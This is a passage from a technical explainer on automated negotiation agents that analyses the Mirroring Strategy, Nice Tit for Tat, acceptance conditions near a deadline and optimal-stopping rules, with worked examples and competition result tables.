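The procedure has a gap in how it responds to fortunate moves. Suppose A is offering high price with fast delivery, and B improves its offer from low price with medium delivery to mid price with fast delivery. Both sides gain 1/6. A cannot respond with a move that also benefits both sides, because its own offer is already on the Pareto frontier. If A follows the steps anyway, it raises its own utility to 5/6 by offering high price with medium delivery, which halves what B would get even though B had improved its offer to A.

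### Who should get the improvement

In step 4, A could keep B's utility fixed and take the gain for itself. Tykhonov argues against this because, if both sides did it, each would see the other's improvement as a selfish move and respond with one of its own, making agreement less likely.

This reasoning works for unfortunate moves but not for concessions. When B concedes, the mirrored reply raises B's utility. If A then improves the offer for itself without lowering B's utility, B still sees a better offer than before, as long as A's model is right. After an unfortunate move, the mirrored reply lowers B's utility, and A wouldn't reverse that loss by taking the gain for itself. In the example, A would return from mid price and late delivery to high price and medium delivery, which it had already offered, so B would get nothing for trying to concede.

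Giving the gain to the opponent is therefore the safer rule when models are imperfect and unfortunate moves are common. However, an opponent that keeps its own improvements will then collect the gains from both sides. The 2009 tournament can't show how much the strategy loses this way, because no version of the strategy in it kept or split the gain.

### The tournament and the trial with people

The tournament covered five domains, each with between 3,125 and 7,128,000 outcomes. The Mirroring Strategy competed against ABMP, Trade-Off, a random bidder and Bayesian Smart. Bayesian Smart is the most useful comparison because it learns preferences with the same method but doesn't wait for the opponent to concede. Tykhonov reports each strategy's average utility as a percentage gain over the random bidder's.

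| Domain | ABMP | Trade-Off | Bayesian Smart | Mirroring Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand car | 16% | 12% | 13% | 14% |
| Party | 13% | 9% | 13% | 14% |
| Service | 14% | 17% | 25% | 38% |
| AMPO versus City | 10% | 13% | 14% | 20% |
| Employment contract | 11% | 40% | 44% | 47% |

The Mirroring Strategy did better than Bayesian Smart in every domain, and ABMP beat it only in the car domain, which ABMP was designed for. The gain over Bayesian Smart in AMPO versus City is notable because the model learns less well in such a large domain. Tykhonov's explanation is that an agent can always match a move in its own utility, even with a poor model of the opponent, and so avoids conceding unilaterally.

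The 38% gain in the service domain needs more caution because it doesn't match the average utilities Tykhonov also lists there. The Mirroring Strategy got 0.769 in one role and 0.805 in the other, compared with 0.748 and 0.800 for Bayesian Smart. Averaged over both roles, the gains over the random bidder are about 44% for mirroring and 42% for Bayesian Smart, not 38% and 25%. The order of the strategies is the same, but on these figures mirroring added very little to what the learned model achieved.

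Forty-two participants first negotiated face to face in the Party domain and then played against the Mirroring Strategy, which had the same preferences as their human opponent. Tykhonov reports that the strategy raised average utility by 5%, and by more than that in 30% of the trials. Participants did not manage to exploit it, but they had only one session in which to find a weakness. The domain was also small, with fairly compatible preferences, and people already reached deals close to the Pareto frontier.

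Tykhonov expected that matching the opponent's moves would lead to fair deals, and measured how far the agreements were from the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash points.

| Domain | Kalai–Smorodinsky: Bayesian Smart | Kalai–Smorodinsky: Mirroring | Nash: Bayesian Smart | Nash: Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-hand car | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Party | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Service | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
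| AMPO versus City | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Employment contract | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The Mirroring Strategy did not aim for either point, but it came closer to both than any rival in three domains and tied for closest in the other two. Most of the differences are only 0.01.

The strategy's deals were usually nearer the Kalai–Smorodinsky point, and mirroring helps to explain why. If both sides open with an outcome worth 1 to themselves and then give up equal amounts of their own utility, they end with equal utilities. On a scale from 0 to 1 with no fallback, the point on the frontier where utilities are equal is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In a domain like Laptop, where this solution differs from the Nash point, mirroring would therefore pull the parties away from the Nash point.

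### Misread moves and concessions without a limit

How the strategy treats honest mistakes depends on whether the model assesses them correctly. In the earlier sequence, B offers low price and fast delivery, then mid price and fast delivery, then low price and medium delivery. If A has to learn B's weights, as in the section on Bayesian updating, its confidence in the true ranking is only 0.70 after the third offer. A correctly classifies the last move as unfortunate, but it estimates B's loss at about 0.07 when the real loss was 0.17. A's mirrored target is then 0.77. The nearest outcome is high price with medium delivery, which A has already offered, so B's attempt gets no response.

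A stubborn opponent can cause a worse error. Suppose B repeats mid price with fast delivery up to round 11, then tries to concede in round 12 by offering low price with medium delivery. The repeated offers have misled A's model, which now gives the true ranking a probability of only 0.03. A therefore concludes that B has raised its own utility at A's expense, and responds by going back to high price with late delivery, which is worth nothing to B.

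The Mirroring Strategy does not specify where A's concessions should stop, even when A knows B's preferences perfectly. Baarslag and colleagues object that an agent which only matches concessions is "far too nice", because it will accept deals worth 1/2 in domains where both sides could get much more. Suppose B goes straight from low price and fast delivery to the compromise of mid price and medium delivery, giving up 1/2 of its own utility and offering A 1/2. A mirrors this by lowering its own demand from 1 to 1/2. The only outcome worth exactly 1/2 to A is the compromise, so they agree on it. A knew enough to see that high price with fast delivery would give both of them 2/3, but the strategy has no rule for stopping there.

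## Reciprocating in proportion to progress towards the Nash point

Unlike the Mirroring Strategy, Nice Tit for Tat has a floor for its concessions, which is its own utility at the estimated Nash point. It concedes the same fraction of the way to this floor as the opponent has moved towards the Nash point from the other side.

### Four ways to repay a concession

An agent can measure the opponent's move by how much utility the opponent gave up or how much the agent gained. Baarslag and colleagues add that the agent can reciprocate by lowering its own utility or by raising the opponent's. The four combinations can lead to different offers. In the table, A has opened with high price and late delivery, and B moves from low price and fast delivery to mid price and fast delivery. This move lowers B's utility by 1/6 and raises A's by 1/3.

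| A measures B's move by | A repays it by | Size of the reply | A's next offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What A gained | Lowering A's utility | 1/3 | High price, fast delivery |
| What A gained | Raising B's utility | 1/3 | High price, medium delivery |
| What B gave up | Lowering A's utility | 1/6 | High price, medium delivery |
| What B gave up | Raising B's utility | 1/6 | Mid price, late delivery |

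Raising B's utility by exactly 1/6 is wasteful here. Only mid price with late delivery does this, and it lowers A's utility as much as high price with fast delivery, which B much prefers.

The Mirroring Strategy combines two of these methods, but Nice Tit for Tat uses A's own utility for both measurements. Baarslag and colleagues chose this because an agent knows its own utility function, while the other three methods need an estimate of the opponent's. If A had B's weights the wrong way round, it would think the step to mid price had lowered B's utility by 1/3 instead of 1/6, and any reply based on B's loss would be twice as large. A's own gain from the step would still be 1/3.

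The drawback is that A gives B no credit for a sacrifice that doesn't help A, and rewards B for moves that help A even when B gives up nothing. If B moves from mid price and medium delivery to high price and fast delivery, B's own utility rises by 1/6, but A still treats the move as a favour it should return. That seems acceptable for an agent that starts with no information about its opponent.

### From matching to a share of the distance

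An agent that only matches its opponent's concessions settles for a utility of 1/2, regardless of which deals are available. If B's opening offer is worth 0 to A and its latest offer is worth u, A asks for a deal worth 1 − u to itself, so they agree when u reaches 1/2.

The car-sale scenario in the 2011 competition shows how much an agent can lose this way. Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues (2013) report in *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* that each side's favourite outcome there is worth nothing to the other, yet some outcome lies within 0.092 of the point where both get 1. The Nash point must therefore give each side at least 0.87, but a plain matcher would still settle for 0.5.

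Nice Tit for Tat replaces the amount of the concession with a share of the distance to the Nash point. Let N be A's utility at the estimated Nash point, b₀ B's opening offer and b its current one. B's progress is

f = (u_A(b) − u_A(b₀)) / (N − u_A(b₀)), capped at 1

and A's target utility is

1 − f(1 − N)

*MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (Buron, Guessoum and Ductor, 2019) also measures progress from the opponent's first bid. In the example that Baarslag and colleagues give, the opponent has come 70% of the way to the Nash point, so the agent makes an offer that is still 30% away from it on the agent's own side. If the Nash point were worth 0.8 to the agent, its target would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.86. The agent then looks among the outcomes worth about that much to itself for those that are best for the opponent according to its model.

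In the running example, N is 2/3 and B's opening offer of low price and fast delivery is worth 0 to A. B's next offer, mid price with fast delivery, is worth 1/3. That is half way to N, so f is 1/2 and A's target is 1 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 5/6. A offers high price with medium delivery. If B then proposes high price with fast delivery, f reaches 1 and A's target falls to 2/3. A accepts because it would now propose the same deal.

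The rule also responds better to the compromise that the Mirroring Strategy handled badly. If B offers mid price with medium delivery, worth 1/2 to A, B has come three quarters of the way to the Nash point and A's target is 3/4. No outcome is worth exactly 3/4 to A, but high price with medium delivery and high price with fast delivery are equally close. If A offers fast delivery, B gets 2/3 and should accept, but if A offers medium delivery, it repeats its previous offer and B gets nothing for its concession. In a domain with thousands of outcomes, this rounding hardly matters.

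### The price of a wrong Nash point

When B's opening offer is worth 0 to A, A gives up (1 − N)/N units of utility for each unit it receives. At N = 2/3, it gives up half a unit. At N = 1/2, it gives up a full unit, so plain matching is the special case in which A believes the Nash point is worth 1/2 to itself. In the car sale, where N is at least 0.87, it gives up at most 0.15 units.

An error in estimating N therefore changes both where A stops and how fast it gets there. The next table shows A's answer to the same offer, mid price with fast delivery, under four estimates of N.

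| A's estimate of N | B's progress | A's target | A's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/6 | 0.40 | 0.93 | High price, late delivery |
| 2/3 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.83 | High price, medium delivery |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | High price, fast delivery |
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.33 | Accept |

If B keeps repeating mid price with fast delivery, A gets B's weights the wrong way round in round 10 and believes that N is 1/2. Under the proportional rule, B's unchanged offer then counts as two thirds of the way to N instead of half, so A drops from 5/6 to 2/3 even though B has conceded nothing more. A's new offer happens to be the true Nash point, so B gets a fair deal sooner by repeating its offer. But if B then offered mid price with medium delivery, A would think that B had reached N, and they would settle for 1/2 each.

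The estimate of 1/3 comes from the section on the Nash solution, where A believes another seller has offered B terms worth 0.6. If B invented that seller, B needs to take only one small step from its opening offer to get A to agree to a deal worth 5/6 to B. A can't protect itself from this lie by measuring concessions in its own utility, because the lie changes the distance by which A judges them.

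If A's estimate of the Nash point is too high, A concedes too little. With N at 5/6, A answers B's first concession by repeating its opening demand, and B may conclude that A doesn't reciprocate at all.

### When the opponent takes a concession back

*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* describes Nice Tit for Tat as "nice in the sense that it does not retaliate". If the opponent's new offer is worse for the agent than the previous one, the agent assumes the opponent made a mistake, keeps its position and waits for a better offer.

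Suppose B moves from mid price and fast delivery to low price and medium delivery, the failed concession from earlier sections. A's utility falls from 1/3 to 1/6. If A measured progress by B's latest offer alone, f would drop to 1/4 and A's target would rise from 0.83 to 0.92. By waiting, A in effect measures progress by B's best offer so far, and its target stays at 0.83. This suits a setting where honest opponents often misjudge what A wants.

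Published accounts of the agent differ slightly on this point. *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016), which uses the agent as an opponent for teams of negotiators, describes it as judging the distance between the Nash point and the opponent's last offer. Taken literally, an agent built that way would retaliate whenever the opponent moved away from the Nash point. The competition paper is the better guide, because it draws on the teams' own descriptions of their agents and because Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker co-wrote it.

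Because A never retaliates, B can trick it into moving early by making a generous offer and withdrawing it after A replies, but B can't push A's offers below N. Suppose there were enough outcomes for B to make an offer worth 0.6 to A. That is 90% of the way to the Nash point, so A's target would fall to 0.7. If B then returned to its opening offer, A would stay at 0.7. The best deal B could get at that target is worth 0.6 to B, less than the 2/3 it would get at the Nash point. As long as N is right, the floor protects A from exploitation, as retaliation does in the prisoner's dilemma.

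### Two such agents can stall

If both sides use the rule, neither has a reason to concede first. With f at 0 the target is 1, so under the formula A opens by asking for everything, although Baarslag and colleagues write that their agent begins by cooperating, as tit for tat does. B also asks for everything. Each then sees that the other has made no progress, and both repeat their opening offers until time runs out and both get 0.

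The two sides can also get stuck halfway to the Nash point. Suppose A offers a high price with medium delivery and B offers a mid price with fast delivery. Each offer is worth 5/6 to the side making it and 1/3 to the other. Each side sees progress of exactly 1/2, sets its target at 5/6 and makes the same offer again.

If the domain had outcomes all along the two straight lines of the frontier, any level of progress would sustain itself in the same way. When A has lowered its own utility a fraction g of the way from 1 to 2/3, its offer is worth 2g/3 to B. B divides this by its own Nash utility of 2/3, gets g, and concedes the same fraction in return.

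This exact balance comes from the straight lines. On a frontier that bulges outwards, the first part of a concession loses the giver little utility and gains the other side a lot, so each side sees more progress than the other thinks it has made. On a quarter-circle frontier, for example, the squares of the two utilities add up to 1 and the Nash point gives each side 0.71. If A goes 1% of the way to that point, B sees progress of 11% and replies in kind. A then sees 35%, and the next replies bring the figure to 63%, 82% and 92%. The Camera scenario in the 2011 competition had a frontier that bulged like this. Even there, two agents that each waited for the other to move first would never start.

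Slight overestimates of the Nash utilities by both agents stop the talks, while slight underestimates lead to a deal. In the straight-line example, suppose each agent thinks its own Nash utility is 3/4, although they can't both have more than 2/3. An agent that has seen progress of 1/2 now sets its target at 0.875, which is worth 0.25 to the other agent. The other agent sees progress of only 1/3, so it makes a smaller concession in reply. If each thought its Nash utility was 0.6, the same step would look like progress of 2/3 and the talks would speed up.

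One way to break the deadlock is for an agent to concede unprompted. B can start by moving to mid price, and A will answer with high price and medium delivery. They are then stuck halfway until B leads again by offering high price with fast delivery, which A accepts. B loses nothing by going first twice, since it still gets 2/3. The risk is that the other agent keeps the concessions without reciprocating.

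A designer can build some of this willingness into the rule. NegMAS, a software library for automated negotiation, gives its tit-for-tat negotiator a kindness setting that makes it concede faster than its opponent. If A returned 10% more progress than it saw and B returned exactly what it saw, eight replies from A would take them from halfway to the Nash point to the point itself. This wouldn't free two agents that were stuck at the start, because 10% more than zero progress is still zero, so they need a concession of some fixed size.

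Nice moves can also restart the talks, and the agent making them gives up no utility. Suppose A has been offering mid price with late delivery because its model is poor. The offer is worth 1/6 to B, a quarter of the way to B's Nash utility. If A switches to high price with fast delivery, its own utility stays at 2/3 but B's rises to its Nash utility. Each agent measures progress in its own utility, so it reciprocates a nice move just as it would a concession that lowered the other agent's utility.

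Nice Tit for Tat looks for these moves by sending several different offers near its target instead of only the one its model ranks highest, which also gives it some protection if the model is wrong. But no nice moves are left once the offers are on the Pareto frontier. In the half-way stall, high price with medium delivery is the only outcome worth 5/6 to A, so the strategy has no other offer to try.

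### What the program adds to the rule

The agent that entered the competition conceded for reasons other than reciprocity. According to the competition paper by Baarslag and colleagues, it made larger concessions towards its target when the domain was large, the discount factor was high or time was running out. In very cooperative scenarios, it aimed for slightly more than its Nash utility. The short paper on the strategy mentions none of these adjustments, and the competition paper doesn't give their sizes.

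The condition about discounting makes sense only if "high" refers to heavy discounting. In that competition, a deal worth U at time t scored U × dᵗ, where d is the discount factor, so with a high d, delay reduces a deal's value only slightly and agents have little reason to hurry. Discounting was heavy in the Laptop scenario, where d was 0.424. Two agents that stalled there until 90% of the available time had passed would keep only 46% of a deal's value.

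A time-based concession breaks the stall because it doesn't depend on f. Suppose that near the deadline A moves its target half of the remaining distance to N. If both sides are stuck at their opening offers, A's target falls from 1 to 5/6 and it offers high price with medium delivery. B sees that A has moved halfway to N and starts to reciprocate. If A moved the whole distance, it would offer high price with fast delivery and B could accept at once.

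The clock concession weakens B's incentive to reciprocate. If A will offer the Nash point at the end whatever B does, B can refuse to move and still get 2/3, the same as if it had cooperated from the start. B can't get more than 2/3 from A's offers, but it has no reason to concede early unless delay makes it worse off. If A didn't make the clock concession, B would lose by refusing to move, but A would lose just as much.

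An agent can't use the time remaining to decide when to concede if it doesn't know the deadline. Buron and colleagues used Nice Tit for Tat as a test opponent for an agent designed for such negotiations. In these, a small company sells its unpaid invoices to a bank or fund, and may break off talks at any moment because its customer has paid. Two agents following the published formula would have no signal that it was time to concede.

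Researchers can still run the 2011 program. Baarslag (2014), in *What to Bid and When to Stop*, says that the yearly public releases of GENIUS contain all the agents from the competition, and Genius' *negotiation strategies* lists Nice Tit for Tat among those included. The NegoLog platform also has a version. Its documentation, negmas_negolog's *Wrapper Classes*, mentions a time bonus near the deadline but not the adjustments for domain size or discounting. An AI system wrote that description from the paper and the source code, so it is weaker evidence than the competition paper. A test of either version also tests the time bonus, so if the agent gives in to a stubborn opponent late in a match, the bonus may be responsible rather than the reciprocity.

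### When the parties disagree about what is fair

With or without a clock, the formula cannot resolve an honest disagreement about the Nash point. Suppose A aims for high price with fast delivery, and B sincerely regards mid price with fast delivery as the balanced deal. If both concede all the way to their targets, A still wants 2/3 and B still wants 5/6, and no outcome satisfies both.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, proposes a rule for this situation. His example is a prisoner's dilemma played four times, in which two players get 12 points each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first player offers to cooperate in three rounds if the second cooperates in all four, which would give the first player 14 points and the second 9. The second player would get one point more than if both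 always defected, but Yudkowsky argues for refusing, because a player known to accept such terms will never be offered anything better.

However, an agent that refused everything short of its own idea of fairness would lose many deals. Yudkowsky proposes that an agent accept less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. A player who considers 12 points each fair should turn down a deal that gives it 11 and the other side 13, but can accept one that gives it 10 and the other side 11. The other side therefore gains nothing by holding a more demanding view of fairness. Each agent would list deals, starting with the one it considers fair and getting steadily worse for both sides, and the two would look for a deal that both lists allow.

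In the running example, A would refuse mid price with fast delivery, because B would get 5/6 instead of 2/3. A could accept mid price with medium delivery, which leaves both with 1/2. Nice Tit for Tat lowers its demands until it reaches its Nash utility and stops there. Yudkowsky's agent starts at the fair point and is willing to accept less, provided that the other side also gets less than it would at that point.

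People disagree about how much the other side should lose. In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each party exactly what the other considers fair for it. Here A would get 1/3 and B would get 2/3, which they could achieve with a lottery. Both would do better than under any deal further down their lists. But B gets the same 2/3 it would have got by agreeing with A, while A loses half its utility. Another commenter objected that B then has no incentive to be reasonable, and that even slight spite would lead it to choose the outcome worse for A.

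A small penalty restores the incentive. If A required B to lose 0.1 for every unit that A loses, B would get 0.63 instead of 0.67 and would do better to accept A's view. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the idea and works through an example in which both players apply that penalty. Full cooperation would give each player 1, but each thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. The best deal both can accept gives them about 0.77 each, almost a quarter less than full cooperation would. The post also proves that a mutually acceptable deal always exists if the players' standards of fairness meet a continuity condition.

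These proposals take the fair point as given. Yudkowsky calls it "magical" and acknowledges that there is no natural way to compare two parties' utilities. The Nash solution could fill that gap, since it doesn't need a common scale. The harder problem for a bargaining agent is getting reliable information about the other party. Yudkowsky's players can read each other's source code, whereas A would have to rely on its model of B at every step to check that B was really losing by the deal. If A had B's weights the wrong way round, it would believe that low price with medium delivery was worth 5/6 to B and refuse it as exploitation, even though B would get only its fair 2/3.

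A comment on *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes a simpler method, in which A rejects unfair offers at random, and more often the more unfair they are. If B proposes mid price with fast delivery, A could accept with a probability just under 4/5. B's expected utility would then be just under 4/5 × 5/6 = 2/3, so it would do slightly better to propose the Nash point. A would expect about 0.27, which is less than its fair share but more than it would get by always refusing. The method works only if a rejection is final. While there is time for another offer, B can propose the same deal again, and with enough repeats A would almost certainly accept it.

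## Deciding when to accept as the deadline nears

The bidding rule determines what A offers, but A also needs a rule for accepting what B offers. If no deal is worth 0, the average result of an acceptance rule is

share of negotiations that end in a deal × average value of a deal

Baarslag and colleagues call the trade-off between the value of a deal and the chance of reaching one the acceptance dilemma. In their experiments, agents that held out for at least 0.9 got deals worth 0.952 on average, but they reached a deal in only 36% of negotiations, so they averaged 0.343 across all negotiations. Agents that accepted anything worth at least 0.2 reached a deal every time and averaged 0.492.

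### Five acceptance conditions

An acceptance condition is the rule by which an agent decides whether to take the offer on the table. Baarslag and colleagues studied conditions that work with any bidding strategy. Let b be B's latest offer, a′ the offer A would make next, a A's previous offer and t the current time. A accepts b in the following cases:

- AC_next(α, β): if α × u_A(b) + β ≥ u_A(a′)
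- AC_prev(α, β): if α × u_A(b) + β ≥ u_A(a)
- AC_const(α): if u_A(b) ≥ α
- AC_time(T): if t ≥ T
- AC_combi(T, α): if AC_next(1, 0) holds, or if t ≥ T and u_A(b) ≥ α

Under plain AC_next (α = 1, β = 0), A accepts any offer at least as good as the one it is about to make. This was the most common acceptance condition among the agents Baarslag and colleagues surveyed. *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies* (2025) lists much the same rule for programs that negotiate cloud-computing contracts. Raising α or β makes A accept offers slightly worse than its own. IAMhaggler, for example, used an α of 1.02 and also accepted any offer worth at least 0.88.

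AC_prev can delay agreement by one exchange, and near the deadline there may not be time for another. Suppose A's last offer was high price with medium delivery, worth 5/6 to A, and B replies with high price and fast delivery, worth 2/3 to A. B has now reached the Nash point, so A would propose the same deal next. A accepts under AC_next, but under AC_prev A compares 2/3 with 5/6, rejects the deal and then proposes it back to B.

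Neither condition accounts for the time left unless the bidding strategy does. If neither side's offers come close enough before the deadline, there is no deal. AC_time avoids this by accepting B's offer at time T, however bad it is. AC_combi is a compromise. After time T, it accepts an offer only if it compares well with B's earlier offers.

For that comparison, A looks back over a window as long as the time remaining. At time t, the window W runs from 2t − 1 to t. In a three-minute negotiation with T = 0.98, A has 3.6 seconds left and looks at B's offers from the previous 3.6 seconds. At 3,000 offers per negotiation, that is about 60 offers. Baarslag and colleagues treat them as a sample of what B might offer in the time remaining, and tested three thresholds:

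- MAX_W: the best offer in the window, as valued by A
- AVG_W: the average value to A of the offers in the window
- MAX_T: the best offer B has made at any time so far

Even when B's current offer meets MAX_W, a better one may still follow. If B's offers were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the chance of a better one in the remaining time would be even. But if A waited for it, A would have to recognise it when it came, and could end up with less if it never did.

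### What the experiment found

Baarslag and colleagues removed the acceptance rules from the seven agents in the 2010 competition and kept their bidding strategies. They then tested each of 102 acceptance conditions on three of the strongest agents, Agent K, Yushu and IAMhaggler, against all seven. The agents played both sides of the four domains from Laptop to Grocery 15 times, for a total of 2,520 negotiations per condition. The table shows some of the results.

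| Condition | Average utility | Share ending in a deal | Average utility of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC_const(0.55) | 0.619 | 92% | 0.671 |
| AC_time(0.95) | 0.648 | 100% | 0.648 |
| AC_prev(1, 0) | 0.680 | 80% | 0.851 |
| AC_next(1, 0) | 0.683 | 81% | 0.843 |
| AC_next(1.02, 0.04) | 0.737 | 89% | 0.830 |
| The agents' own rules | 0.737 | 89% | 0.774 |
| AC_combi(0.99, MAX_T) | 0.737 | 93% | 0.796 |
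| AC_combi(0.98, AVG_W) | 0.754 | 100% | 0.757 |
| AC_combi(0.98, MAX_W) | 0.762 | 100% | 0.764 |

The published figures for the agents' own rules can't all be right, because 89% of 0.774 is only 0.69. An average deal of about 0.83 would fit the other two figures.

AC_combi with MAX_W did about 12% better than plain AC_next and 3% better than the best-tuned AC_next in the table. Its deals were worth less on average, but it almost always reached one. MAX_T did worse because agents using it waited for the opponent to match its best earlier offer, which often didn't happen.

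A threshold of 0.55 was the best constant overall, but the best value varied widely between domains. It was around 0.6 in Itex–Cypress and between 0.7 and 0.8 in Grocery. An agent that doesn't know its opponent's preferences has no reliable way to choose the best value in advance. A high constant is still useful alongside another condition, because it lets the agent accept an unexpectedly good offer.

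### Opponents that could not accept

Baarslag and colleagues disabled the opponents' acceptance rules in this experiment so that any difference in results would come from the condition being tested. As a result, an agent that held out to the end always got 0, whereas an opponent able to accept might have given in first and taken the agent's own, better offer.

The set-up therefore favours rules that give in at the last moment over rules that never do. Under plain AC_next, 19% of negotiations ended without a deal. If the opponents had given in at the end of about half of those, on terms as good as the agent's other deals, AC_next would have matched AC_combi. For the tuned version, a little over a quarter would have been enough. Both estimates are probably too low, because they assume that AC_combi would have gained nothing from opponents that could accept.

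With AC_time, average utility rose from 0.533 when agents accepted at 10% of the negotiation time to 0.648 when they accepted at 95%. Baarslag and colleagues note that accepting as late as possible was best because these domains had no discounting, so waiting did not reduce the utility of a deal. The ban on opponents accepting does not explain the advantage of late acceptance, which might have been even larger without the ban.

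### The stalled negotiation

Nice Tit for Tat uses AC_combi, so its acceptance rule matters most when its bidding rule has stalled. In the half-way stall from the previous section, A keeps offering high price with medium delivery and B keeps offering mid price with fast delivery. Each agent values its own offer at 5/6 and the other's at 1/3.

AC_next never leads to a deal here, because B's offer is worth only 1/3 to the other agent, which would get 5/6 from its own next offer. The tuned version doesn't help, since it raises the value of B's offer only to 0.38.

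Under AC_combi(0.98, MAX_W), the stall ends in an unbalanced deal. Every offer in A's window is worth 1/3 to A, so MAX_W is also 1/3 and B's next repeated offer meets the condition. The same is true for B. Whichever agent has the first turn after 98% of the time has passed accepts 1/3 and leaves the other with 5/6. AVG_W and MAX_T give the same result because the averages and maximums are all 1/3. This result depends on the "≥" in the formula. Baarslag and colleagues describe the condition in words as requiring an offer better than the earlier ones, and a repeated offer would never meet that stricter rule.

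If each agent is equally likely to have that turn, each can expect 7/12, or about 0.58, compared with the 2/3 that both would get at the Nash point. Which agent gets the better deal could depend on a few milliseconds of computing time.

Each agent also has a reason to set T later than the other does. If A uses 0.98 and B uses 0.99, A always accepts first and gets 1/3. A could move to 0.995, but B could then move later too, and eventually both would risk missing the deadline. The experiment didn't test this because the opponents in it couldn't accept offers.

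An opponent can exploit the rule. Nice Tit for Tat will not offer a deal worth less to itself than its estimated Nash utility, but AC_combi places no such limit on what it accepts. B can therefore move to mid price with fast delivery, ignore A's reciprocal offers and wait. If A applies its late rule first, B gets 5/6, more than the 2/3 it could get by conceding all the way to the Nash point, so B has little incentive to reciprocate.

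A does better if it breaks the stall before time T by conceding to the Nash point, either unprompted or through its time-based concessions. A reciprocating B accepts, and A gets 2/3, twice what it would get by accepting B's offer. A stubborn B that knows A's acceptance rule could still refuse and wait.

To deter that, A could add a minimum value to the late rule, such as its estimated Nash utility, but it would then lose some deals. It could also reject unfair offers at random, as proposed at the end of the previous section, since rejections in the last few seconds are nearly final. But A can't be sure which turn is the last, and the policy deters B only if B knows about it beforehand.

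### Acceptance as optimal stopping

AC_combi uses recent offers as a rough guide to future ones. In *Accepting Optimally in Automated Negotiation with Incomplete Information*, Baarslag and Hindriks (2013) instead calculate the best time to accept, given a probability distribution for the offers still to come. This is an optimal stopping problem because A sees the offers one at a time, can accept only the current one, and wants the highest expected utility.

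Treating B's offers as random is reasonable because B can't tell which one A would like best among the offers that suit B. In the 2011 competition, only 25% of moves were better for the other side than the previous offer.

Let vⱼ be A's expected result if it rejects the current offer and j more are still to come. A should accept any offer worth at least vⱼ. With no offers left, rejecting leads to 0, so v₀ = 0. The other values follow from

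vⱼ = E[max(X, vⱼ₋₁)]

where X is the value to A of B's next offer. A will either accept that offer or continue with one fewer to come, whichever is worth more.

If X is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, it falls below vⱼ₋₁ with probability vⱼ₋₁, and A then continues. Otherwise A accepts an offer worth (1 + vⱼ₋₁)/2 on average. Adding the two cases gives

vⱼ = 1/2 + vⱼ₋₁²/2

With one offer to come, A should accept anything worth at least 0.5, and with two to come, at least 0.625.

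The same method works for discrete outcomes. Suppose B picks at random from the four outcomes worth at least 0.6 to itself, which are worth 2/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 0 to A. Then v₁ is the average, 0.29, and v₂ is 0.40. If B offers mid price with fast delivery, worth 1/3 to A, A should accept if one more offer is to come but refuse if two are.

In a real-time negotiation, A doesn't know how many offers remain. Katriel (2025), in *The Cayley-Moser problem with Poissonian arrival of offers*, solves a version in which offers arrive at random times, at an average rate λ. Let μ be the threshold with time s left. In a short extra interval, the chance of an offer is λ times the interval's length. An offer raises the expected result by E[max(X − μ, 0)] on average, so the threshold changes with the time left at the rate

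dμ/ds = λ × E[max(X − μ, 0)]

For offers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the solution is

μ(s) = 1 − 2/(λs + 2/(1 − r))

where r is what A gets if time runs out. If r is 0, this simplifies to λs/(λs + 2), and λs is the expected number of offers left. The table compares the thresholds. England–Zimbabwe uses the real distribution of A's utilities in that domain, with B choosing outcomes at random.

| Offers still to come (known or expected) | Even spread, known number | England–Zimbabwe, known number | Even spread, random arrivals | Random arrivals, fallback of 0.6 |
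|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Not knowing how many offers remain matters mainly near the end. An agent that expects one more offer may get none, so it should accept 0.33 instead of holding out for 0.50. The difference disappears when there are 100 offers to come.

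Baarslag and Hindriks tested their rule against an opponent that proposed random divisions of a pie. The rule got 86% of the pie on average with ten rounds and 98% with 100, as the theory predicts, and did better than all the competition agents they tested. A fixed threshold does almost as well when many offers remain. With 100 offers left, the best fixed threshold averages 96.9% of the pie, compared with 98.1% for the optimal rule. With two left, the figures are 59.3% and 62.5%.

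Most opponents change their offers over time, and the agent has to predict how. Baarslag and Hindriks fitted a statistical model to the offers received so far and calculated acceptance thresholds from its predictions. When they used the predictions directly, the agent overestimated how much the opponents would concede and held out for too much. A cruder version, which treated every value between 0 and an estimated maximum as equally likely, did better than all the existing acceptance rules in the test.

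None of this helps A in the stalled negotiation. If B will repeat an offer worth 1/3 until the deadline, A can get at most 1/3 by waiting, so under the theory A should accept. By the same reasoning, B should accept A's offer. The model takes the other side's future offers as given, but the better deal depends on A making an offer that changes what B does next. Baarslag and Hindriks acknowledge that their model leaves this out, and the opponents they used also couldn't accept offers.

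### Discounting and fallbacks

When delay reduces the value of a deal, A should accept more readily. Suppose each further round reduces a deal's value by 10% and offers are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. The threshold then never rises above 0.63, however many offers remain, whereas without discounting it approaches 1. A fixed loss per offer has a similar effect. *BEACON* (2025), which applies stopping theory to sampling from language models, describes the classical case in which the searcher can return to the best offer so far. The searcher should stop once the expected improvement from another offer is less than the loss. For evenly spread offers, a loss of 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.8, and a loss of 0.08 lowers it to 0.6.

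A rule that waits until 98% of the time has passed therefore suits only negotiations with little discounting. With the discount factor of 0.424 from the 2011 Laptop scenario, accepting 1/3 at that point would give A only 0.14. A should have accepted at the start if it expected B to repeat the same offer until the end.

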